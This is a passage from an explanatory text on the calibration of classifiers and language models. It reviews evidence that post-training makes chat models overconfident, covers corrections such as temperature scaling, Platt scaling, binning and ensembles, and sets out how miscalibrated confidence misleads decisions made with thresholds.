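OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 were an early sign that reinforcement learning harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, as shown in OpenAI's plots, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints.

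*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Base: accuracy | ECE | Chat: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6 points | 69.1% | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7 points | 79.3% | 10.9 points |
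| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3 points | 73.0% | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0 points | 83.2% | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2 points | 58.1% | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3 points | 74.5% | 24.5 points |

On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and ECE by 15.8. If the chat models are overconfident at every level, their average confidence must have risen by at least 20 points, more than four times as much as their accuracy. The small Gemma model's ECE is about the same as its error rate, as it would be if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options. For a model that is certain of every answer, that would be only half the error rate, so the figures seem to cover just the chosen option.)

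Chat models normally receive their input in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without the template, their average ECE was still 13.1 points higher than that of the base models, so the training caused most of the increase.

The template matters more when a researcher asks a chat model whether an answer is true and reads off the probability of the token "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this probability was 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

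Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked separately at the MMLU questions that a base model and its chat version answered identically, so the two models were equally accurate on them. Their intermediate layers also made similar predictions, but post-training had raised the chat model's final confidence.

Free-form answers show a similar effect. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the token probabilities of answers to trivia questions. Scoring a Llama 3.1 chat model's answers with its own probabilities gave an ECE of 17.3 points, while scoring the same answers with the base model's probabilities gave 3.1. But on two harder sets of questions, the base model's probabilities still gave ECEs of 25 and 30 points. Some of this error may come from averaging over easy words, and some from using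 one model to score another's answers.

They also measured Olmo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Its ECE on trivia was 16.3 points after instruction tuning, 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after training with rewards for checkable answers.

The evidence on instruction tuning alone is mixed. The Apple researchers compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that instruction tuning did little harm to calibration, while preference training made it much worse. They expected this because instruction tuning still minimises log loss. But instruction tuning uses a much smaller collection of text in a different style, so a model calibrated on that text may not be calibrated on trivia.

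Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work for why preference training makes models overconfident. One is that the models developers use to score answers tend to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. The other is that training towards preferred answers can shift too much probability from the alternatives to one answer.

### Rewards for correct answers

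Rewarding a model for correct answers seems unlikely to make it overconfident, but simple arithmetic shows how it can. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability q and gets 1 point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, whereas log loss would have been lowest at q = 0.6. The reward therefore makes the model always choose the likelier answer, A, and its probabilities stop showing how uncertain that answer is. Finite data isn't the cause of this overconfidence, because the reward would still be highest at q = 1 with more data.

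*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two kinds of training, using Qwen3 models and 500 training examples for each task. One version minimised log loss on the answer token alone. The other wrote out its reasoning and received a reward if its final answer was right.

| Model and task | Start: accuracy | ECE | Log loss: accuracy | ECE | Reward: accuracy | ECE |
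|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, common-sense questions | 67.5% | 29.9 | 68.6% | 7.4 | 73.7% | 24.4 |
| 8B, common-sense questions | 80.5% | 16.8 | 81.3% | 6.0 | 83.8% | 14.8 |
| 8B, harmful-content detection | 81.8% | 17.3 | 88.1% | 3.9 | 88.8% | 10.7 |

The rewards improved accuracy most, and they even lowered the ECE a little. But the ECE stayed close to the error rate, which means almost every mistake still had a confidence near 100%. The ECE fell only because the models made fewer mistakes. Their confidence was so high at the start that it could hardly rise, so here accuracy rose faster than confidence.

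Training with log loss greatly improved calibration, including on two related datasets that the models had not trained on. Under the finite-data explanation, 500 examples should be far too few to keep an 8-billion-parameter network calibrated. Presumably the network had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining, and the short extra training mainly changed the scale of its probabilities.

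Yaldiz and colleagues also give a reason why confidence is uninformative after reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", then B is almost certain to be the next token, even when the reasoning is wrong. The final token's probability reflects how clearly the preceding text states an answer, not any uncertainty in the earlier steps. They argue that rewards can't fix this, because the models almost never produce reasoning that leads to a suitably uncertain final token.

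Ma and colleagues found the same shift on competition mathematics, measuring confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response. As they rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct solutions, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, and its ECE fell from 46.1 to 37.0 points. But their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 43.1 to 50.5 points.

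These figures are inconsistent, so they call for some caution. An average confidence of 0.88 with an accuracy of 27.5% would imply an ECE of at least 60 points. The reported overconfidence measure also exceeds the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula. Confidence clearly rose, but the size of the remaining error is less certain.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) asked models each trivia question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Calibration got worse after instruction tuning alone and after reinforcement learning alone. But one 32-billion-parameter model that went through both had an ECE of 12.0 points, compared with 14.6 for its base model. With only ten answers per question, each confidence could easily be off by 15 points, so a difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence that calibration improved. The result does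 show that post-training doesn't always make calibration much worse.

### Commercial models

Outsiders can also measure some commercial models when the provider reveals token probabilities. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. A softmax over finite logits never gives exactly 1, so these values must be rounded. Because nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's answers have the same reported confidence, a user can't use it to tell which of them are more likely to be wrong.

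GPT-4o is now an old model, and the open models in these studies are much smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026. The newer systems make fewer mistakes on tests like MMLU, which by itself lowers their ECE on those tests. But fewer mistakes would not make them less confident when they are wrong, so they need to be tested on questions hard enough for them to get wrong.

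## Can overconfidence be corrected?

A simple correction removes most of the overconfidence of many neural networks. It needs labelled cases that the network hasn't trained on and that resemble the ones it will classify later. It changes the probabilities but doesn't make the network better at telling the classes apart.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

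1. Train the network as usual, then fix its weights.
2. Run it on held-out data and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss on those data.
4. Divide the logits of all future cases by that T.

A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The training data would not work in step 3, because an overconfident network is usually well calibrated on that data and the best T would be close to 1. Guo and colleagues report that finding T takes a fraction of a second.

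For the constructed network with 1,000 test cases, the best T is about 2.4, which is 1 divided by its calibration slope of 0.41. The table shows how this T changes the network's confidence.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| 0.65 | 0.564 | 0.583 |
| 0.75 | 0.612 | 0.650 |
| 0.85 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
| 0.98 | 0.835 | 0.829 |

The ECE falls from 13.4 points to about 1.2, no more than chance would produce in a calibrated model. The middle rows are slightly too low because one number is used for every level of confidence. The predictions don't change, so the accuracy stays at 76.9%.

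The correction lowers the network's log loss from 0.68 to 0.52. The original value was barely better than the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes a probability of 50% in every case. The network now has a lower log loss than the linear model, which scores 0.56, as well as higher accuracy.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which temperature scaling can fully correct miscalibration. If two classes are equally common and their inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, some temperature T perfectly calibrates any linear model that does better than chance. Real networks meet such conditions only roughly.

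### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, a method for two classes, fits a logistic regression to the logit z on held-out data and replaces the model's probability with

σ(a × z + b)

Platt scaling fits the same regression that gives the calibration slope and intercept, and uses it to change the predictions, replacing each log-odds z with az + b. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Adding b can correct a model that gives one class too high a probability on every input. For example, if all of a model's log-odds are 1 too high, Platt scaling can correct them with a = 1 and b = −1. No temperature can do this, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5.

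Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces each future prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. In the constructed example, every confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 would become 0.83. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, using the merging algorithm that Dimitriadis and colleagues apply to reliability diagrams. The algorithm never gives a higher original probability a lower corrected one.

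Histogram binning and isotonic regression can correct errors that temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't. The linear model for drug doses was miscalibrated even though its calibration slope was exactly 1, so temperature scaling would give T = 1 and change nothing. Platt scaling wouldn't help either. With enough held-out data, histogram binning or isotonic regression would recover the true probability for each dose.

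However, histogram binning and isotonic regression need more held-out data than temperature scaling. With 100 held-out cases like those in the constructed example, temperature scaling would usually turn the network's 0.98 into a value between 0.73 and 0.90. With 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to 0.81 to 0.86. Histogram binning would do about as well in the crowded top bin, but with 100 held-out cases the lowest bin would hold only about five, and its frequency would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Isotonic regression can also output exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale if the few held-out cases there all have the same outcome, and a single later mistake there makes the log loss infinite.

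### When the correction itself overfits

A correction is a small model trained on held-out data, so it can overfit for the same reason as the network. Guo and colleagues tested two extensions of Platt scaling to many classes. Vector scaling learns a multiplier and a shift for each class. Matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original logits, which requires K² + K parameters for K classes. The table gives the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet after each correction, with 5,000 held-out images in both cases.

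| Correction | Numbers learned: CIFAR-10 | ECE | Numbers learned: CIFAR-100 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.6 points | | 16.5 points |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 0.9 | 200 | 1.3 |
| Matrix scaling | 110 | 1.0 | 10,100 | 25.5 |
| Histogram binning | Varies | 0.6 | Varies | 2.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Varies | 0.8 | Varies | 5.0 |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had two parameters to fit for every held-out image, and it made the network's calibration worse. On ImageNet, it had about a million parameters in total and failed to converge. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. It did so because the main fault of these networks was the overall size of their logits.

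### Restraining the network during training

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Weight decay slows the growth of the logits, and early stopping ends training before they grow too large. Wu and colleagues used early stopping to bring logistic regression's predicted probabilities close to the true ones.

More training data addresses the cause directly. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of three penalties on confidence, they looked for the strength that gave the lowest ECE. The more images they used, the weaker the best penalty was.

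Data augmentation, such as adding mirror images of the training pictures, makes memorising harder, but the network may still need a correction. Berta and colleagues trained image networks with augmentation and weight decay, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Temperature scaling still reduced the test loss of these networks significantly.

### Averaging several networks

Another approach is to train an ensemble, which is several networks with different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. If three networks give "ill" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the average is 0.97. If they disagree, giving 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.66, even though each network gives its own answer a probability of at least 0.90.

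The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it equals that average only when they all predict the same class. Accuracy usually rises too, because the networks make partly different mistakes. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce overconfidence. But the networks train on the same labels, so averaging can't remove errors they all share. Lookup tables fitted to the same three labels per cell would be identical, and their average would be as overconfident as each one.

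If an ensemble's members are already calibrated, averaging their predictions makes the ensemble underconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports this for well-calibrated networks that forecast El Niño. Temperature scaling of the ensemble corrected the underconfidence.

The order of averaging and calibration matters in an ensemble. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found on CIFAR-100 that calibrating each member doesn't produce a calibrated ensemble, and that the best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best temperatures for its members. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the average.

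Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecules, tables and news articles. They compared stopping each network at its own best point with stopping all of them when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving. The second rule trained the networks for longer and generally worsened their individual calibration, but it improved the ensemble's accuracy and log loss. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit. The main drawback of an ensemble is the extra computation, since eight networks take about eight times as much as one to train and use.

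### Should training avoid overconfidence at all?

If temperature scaling can remove overconfidence after training, preventing it during training may be unnecessary. Wang, Feng and Zhang argue that preventing it can even do harm. They compared ordinary log loss with three alternatives: label smoothing, an L1 penalty on the logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence. The table gives the ECE in points before and after temperature scaling.

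| Training objective | CIFAR-10: before | After | CIFAR-100: before | After | 20 Newsgroups: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 6.4 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 20.8 | 3.1 |
| Label smoothing | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| L1 penalty | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Focal loss | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Models trained with log loss had by far the worst calibration before correction. After correction, they had the best calibration on CIFAR-10, tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and ranked second on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts.

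Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information. Suppose half the cases are easy, with an accuracy of 99%, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 60%. An overconfident network might give them confidences of 0.9999 and 0.69, and a temperature of 2 would correct both. A heavily penalised network might give every case 0.80. Its ECE before correction is lower, at 0.5 percentage points against 5, but no correction of its confidence can separate the easy cases from the hard ones. In their experiments, the penalties brought the logits of training examples that the network had learned early closer to those of examples it had learned late.

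The comparison is somewhat biased against the penalties, because Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength to minimize ECE before correction. A weaker penalty might have done better after correction.

Berta and colleagues reach a related conclusion by splitting the expected log loss into two parts. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the outputs, and the calibration error is the loss that this adjustment would remove. The constructed network's log loss of 0.682 consists of a refinement error of about 0.516 and a calibration error of about 0.166. Temperature scaling removes nearly all of the calibration error but none of the refinement error, so training should concentrate on reducing the refinement error.

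The two errors usually reach their lowest points at different times, so stopping training at the lowest validation loss usually minimizes neither. Berta and colleagues fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling, along with its temperature. For two kinds of image network on three datasets, this gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest unscaled validation loss and scaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were less clear on smaller datasets, where it is easier to overfit the validation data.

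Choosing a model by its loss after correction doesn't always mean training longer or using weaker penalties. In the paper's theory of logistic regression, refinement error reaches its minimum before calibration error does when only a few features are informative. Developers can still use weight decay or label smoothing, as long as they judge the result by its loss after correction.

### Training and calibrating together

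Some researchers prefer to calibrate a network while training it. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) point out in *Calibration in One Go* that a later correction can only adjust the network that training happened to produce, although many different networks fit the training data about equally well. A separate correction also uses up labelled data, and a network with many tasks may need a correction for each task. Their test on photographs of faces had 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has big lips, so correcting the network after training required 40 temperatures.

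Their simplest method trains the network's last layer more slowly than the rest, with the usual log loss and no held-out calibration data. The table shows its results for a 101-layer ResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Log loss | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
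| Slower last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

On CIFAR-10 the method only matched temperature scaling, and matrix scaling on held-out data did better than both, with a log loss of 0.28. The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but part of it comes from higher accuracy, and the ordinary network was a weak baseline, since the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues had already reached 72.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 2017. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the method did worse than temperature scaling, with a log loss of 1.57 compared with 1.19.

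The last layer is fitted only to training data, where overconfidence is barely visible, so it can't be correcting the network the way a temperature does. More likely, the slower learning produces a different network that overfits less.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature may not suit all the kinds of question people ask chat models. Their method, CALM, fine-tunes the model with log loss while adjusting a scale and a shift for each token to make the predictions less concentrated. They tested it on multiple-choice questions after fitting it to either general questions or similar multiple-choice ones. The figures are ECEs in points.

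| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted to general questions: temperature | CALM | Fitted to similar questions: temperature | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Olmo 2 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 25.3 |

A temperature fitted to general questions worsened calibration for two of the four models, and CALM calibrated three of the four better than that temperature did. But CALM reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between runs. When the temperature was fitted to questions similar to the test questions, it calibrated every model better than CALM did, without changing accuracy. The case for joint training is therefore strongest when nobody can collect labelled examples of the questions the model will face.

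### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of corrections so far. It covers 1,791 pairs of a dataset and a trained model, mostly for tabular data and some for images. *CalArena* fitted dozens of corrections to each model's validation predictions and measured the results on the same model's test predictions.

The corrections were ranked by how much they lowered the Brier score, not by ECE, because a correction that predicted the base rate for every case would score well on ECE. Each correction's win rate is the average share of its competitors, including the uncorrected model, that it beat.

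| Type of model | Two classes: best win rate | Uncorrected | More classes: best win rate | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models | About 0.6 | About 0.5 | Nearly 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Recent tabular models | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Image models | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 | Nearly 0.95 | Below 0.2 |

For two classes, the best methods overall were Platt scaling and two similar methods with three parameters each, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. For more classes, structured matrix scaling worked best. It has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but it penalises them according to the number of classes and held-out cases. A flexible correction, like a flexible network, can therefore work well with regularisation.

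In CalArena, binning methods often made the Brier score worse even when they improved the ECE. Venn–Abers predictors had the largest average gain in log loss in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, but in CalArena they barely improved on no correction for tabular data. The two studies used different scores, and removing a few extreme mistakes improves log loss much more than it improves the score CalArena used. CalArena didn't include language models.

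### When correction does nothing or harm

Correction does little for a model that is already calibrated. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a network that classified Reuters news articles from 0.85 to 0.91 points. In CalArena, no method consistently improved classical tabular models on two-class problems. When a model is almost calibrated, the noise in the fitted correction can easily outweigh the error it removes. On CIFAR-100, histogram binning raised the ECE of the old LeNet network from 4.9 to 6.5 points.

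Holding out data also leaves the network with less to train on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that setting aside 1–5% of the data usually worked best for their ensembles. Holding out less made the temperature unreliable, and holding out much more made the networks worse.

No correction can restore distinctions that the reported confidence has lost. For example, GPT-4o Mini's confidence was rounded to exactly 1.0 for many MMLU answers. The log-odds of 1.0 are infinite, so dividing them by a temperature changes nothing. Histogram binning could lower these confidences, but only to the same number.

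## What goes wrong when people act on a classifier's confidence?

Someone who lets a classifier act without review above a certain confidence is deciding how many mistakes to accept. If the classifier is overconfident, it makes more mistakes above that threshold than they intended to accept, and nobody checks the cases where they occur.

### Acting without review above 0.9

Suppose that, for both the constructed linear model and network, an organisation acts on every prediction with confidence above 0.9 and has a person check the rest.

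| Out of 1,000 cases | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on without review | 100 | 680 |
| Errors to expect from the confidence | 6 | 14 |
| Actual errors | 7 | 116 |
| Left for a person to check | 900 | 320 |

The network seems to save 580 checks for only eight extra errors, but it actually lets through 109 more errors than the linear model.

A cutoff of 0.9 makes sense if an unnoticed error costs ten times as much as a check, because acting at a confidence of 0.9 then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1 check. If the checker always finds the right answer, using the network costs as much as 320 + 116 × 10 = 1,480 checks, and using the linear model costs as much as 900 + 7 × 10 = 970. Checking every case by hand would take 1,000 checks, so under this rule the network is worse than no classifier. If the network's confidence had been accurate, the cost would have been about 460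 checks.

Temperature scaling with T = 2.4 raises the cutoff on the network's original confidence from 0.9 to about 0.995. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, and multiplying them by 2.4 gives 5.27, the log-odds of 0.995. A case with an original confidence of 0.98 now goes to a person, so most of the apparent reduction in human review disappears.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works out when to act in a medical example, where an image may show a blast cell, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. Intervening gains 1 − t if the cell is there and loses t if it isn't, while doing nothing gains 0. If the probability of a blast cell is p, the expected gain from intervening is

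p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The doctor should therefore intervene whenever p is above t. The threshold depends only on how the costs of the two errors compare:

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, the doctor should test every patient whose probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, including many who are probably healthy. Elkan (2001) makes the same point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

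Overconfidence is dangerous at a threshold this low. Suppose the constructed network is predicting illness, and half of its 680 most confident predictions are "healthy". It gives these 340 patients an average risk of 2%, so the doctor sends them home. If the errors are again spread evenly over the two classes, 58 of these patients are ill. Missing them does as much harm as 522 needless tests, whereas testing all 340 patients would have meant only 282 needless tests.

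If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. This kind of overconfidence pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 but never across 0.5, so it doesn't change the decisions.

### Ranking cases

Some tasks only require ranking cases correctly. If staff have time to check 320 of the network's predictions, the 320 least confident ones contain 115 errors, while a random 320 would contain about 74. Temperature scaling wouldn't improve this, because with two classes it leaves the ranking unchanged.

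A fixed decision threshold can also work with inaccurate probabilities if someone sets it using real outcomes. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, which tends to rank cases correctly although its probabilities are too extreme. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) similarly found that all the language models it tested in emergency triage separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Choosing each model's threshold from cases that people had already reviewed could compensate for systematic errors.

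However, a threshold chosen this way suits only one set of costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a classifier used for a single decision needs to be calibrated only at that decision's threshold, but using it with different costs requires calibration at other thresholds too.

In Elkan's credit card example, the costs change with every payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the full x, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Comparing the expected results shows that the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above

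(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

This threshold is about 15% for a $100 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. With calibrated probabilities, the bank can use the formula for any amount instead of finding a separate threshold for each one by trial and error.

Calibrated probabilities also let us adjust for a change in how common a condition is. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people gives a patient a 0.9 probability of illness, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where only 10% of patients are ill, the odds before looking at the patient are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. These starting odds are nine times lower, so the patient's odds of illness drop from 9 to 1 to even, a probability of 0.5. This assumes that the 0.9 was correct for the training population, and that the clinic's ill and healthy patients resemble the ill and healthy people in the training data.

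### Totals and combined evidence

Estimating a total from predicted probabilities also requires them to be calibrated. Richardson and Pospisil give the example of online advertising at Google in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*. Predicting the number of clicks requires calibration, but ranking advertisements by their chance of a click doesn't. The constructed network's confidence implies 97 errors in 1,000 cases, but it makes 231, so anyone who planned for 97 would face more than twice as many.

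Overconfidence has even larger effects when someone combines several predictions. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two networks independently predict the same one, each with a confidence of 0.98. The odds that each prediction is right are then 49 to 1, and multiplying them gives about 2,400 to 1. If predictions like these are right only 83% of the time, the odds for each are 4.9 to 1, and the combined odds are about 24 to 1. The chance of error is then about 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 2,400.

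An overconfident source can also outweigh a better one. If a calibrated test gives the other class a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the network's odds of 49 to 1 outweigh the test's. The network's correct odds of 4.9 to 1 would not.

Systems in which one model feeds another can also fail in ways that are hard to trace. Richardson and Pospisil describe a model that estimates how important an email is and passes the result to a spam filter. If the first model starts giving probabilities that are too high, raising its threshold seems to solve the problem. But the filter still receives the inflated probabilities and lets more spam through.

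### A threshold that filters nothing

In Erol's *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model's confidence was no help in deciding which answers to check. The model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about pictures. On one test, all 2,000 of its answers fell in the top confidence bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, with a mean confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% were correct. Accepting every answer with confidence above 0.9 without review would have let through 888 wrong answers, while the mean confidence implied about two.

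On a second test, which asked for captions, the model's confidence again fell in the top bin for every answer, but about 91% of the answers counted as correct under lenient scoring that required only one matching word. The same level of confidence therefore went with very different accuracies on the two tests. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was less accurate on the questions, at 47.8%, but its confidence was spread over several bins and its ECE was about half as large.

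Erol measured confidence by averaging the token probabilities in each answer, and warns that this may have caused part of the effect because the answers were short. Erol concludes that this confidence provides no information about which answers are right. Ten wide bins can't fully establish this, because the confidence of right and wrong answers could still differ in the third or fourth decimal place, but few people who set a threshold would look for a difference that small.

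### Right on average, wrong for a group

A calibrated model can still lead to bad decisions for some groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 200 of them turn out to be ill. The model is calibrated for these patients as a whole, but the risk differs between two groups:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Ill | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 20% | 120 | 15% |
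| B | 200 | 20% | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

If missing a case does three times as much harm as a needless test, doctors should test patients with a risk above 25%. Doctors who follow the model test nobody. Testing everyone in group B would find 80 ill patients and involve 120 needless tests. Missing those 80 patients does as much harm as 240 needless tests, so the model's error does a net harm equal to 120 needless tests, all of it from group B.

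Multicalibration is a stricter standard that addresses this problem. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and women over 70. For every group g and every predicted risk p,

P(ill | predicted risk = p, member of g) = p

In practice, people allow a small error. To approach the standard, they can find a group and a risk level where the prediction is clearly wrong, correct it, and repeat until no large error remains. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of patients it affects times the square of the gap between predicted and actual risk. Raising group B's predicted risk from 20% to 40% lowers it by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop.

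Calibrating a model for separate groups is limited mainly by data. With only ten patients in group B, the measured risk would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Richardson and Pospisil recommend calibrating the model as a whole first, then for a few groups that matter to important decisions. They note that only the true probabilities are calibrated for every possible group.

Even a multicalibrated model can be wrong about individuals. Group B's 40% risk could be the average of 100 people at 10% and 100 at 70%. If nothing in the data distinguishes these two sets of people, no check by group will reveal the difference.

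### The same threshold on a different task

A threshold that works on one kind of case can fail on another. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. They accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and left the rest for review. On 172 exam questions in Spanish, 130 answers met the threshold, and 98.5% of those were correct.

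They then gave Jev descriptions of patients and asked it to choose among 5 to 18 diagnoses. In the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was an option, Jev's average probability was 66%, but only 50% of its answers were correct. The same rule accepted 13 answers, and two of them were wrong. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise error rate, but the exam results would have been a poor guide to the rule's safety in diagnosis.

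### Near-certainty far from the training data

Confidence can become arbitrarily high on inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units and similar parts. Their argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat borders. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
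2. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards in a straight line. After crossing a finite number of borders, it stays in one region.
3. In that region, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in a region. The small XOR network from the first section shows both the rule and an exception. Its logit for "different" is 4 times the gap between its two inputs, minus 2. For the input (10, 0), the logit is 38, so the confidence is almost 1. But if the inputs are equal, the logit stays at −2 however large they become, and the confidence stays at 0.88.

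A linear model behaves the same way, since its single region covers the whole space. Suppose a logistic regression predicts a disease from a blood test, with a logit of 0.02 × (reading − 100). A reading of 150 gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. If someone leaves out a decimal point and enters 150.0 as 1500, the logit becomes 28, and the model gives the patient less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being healthy. Having many training cases per feature doesn't prevent this. Temperature scaling doesn't either, because it divides the logits by a fixed number, and a larger input still makes the model just as certain.

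The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested networks on ordinary images from other collections. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, although none of its ten classes could be right. Training it to give low confidence on noise images reduced this to 26%. But its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like its training images, was still 76%.

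*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds to a ReLU network an extra class whose score dominates the others as the input moves away from the training data. The paper proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from that data.

### Ordinary changes in the data

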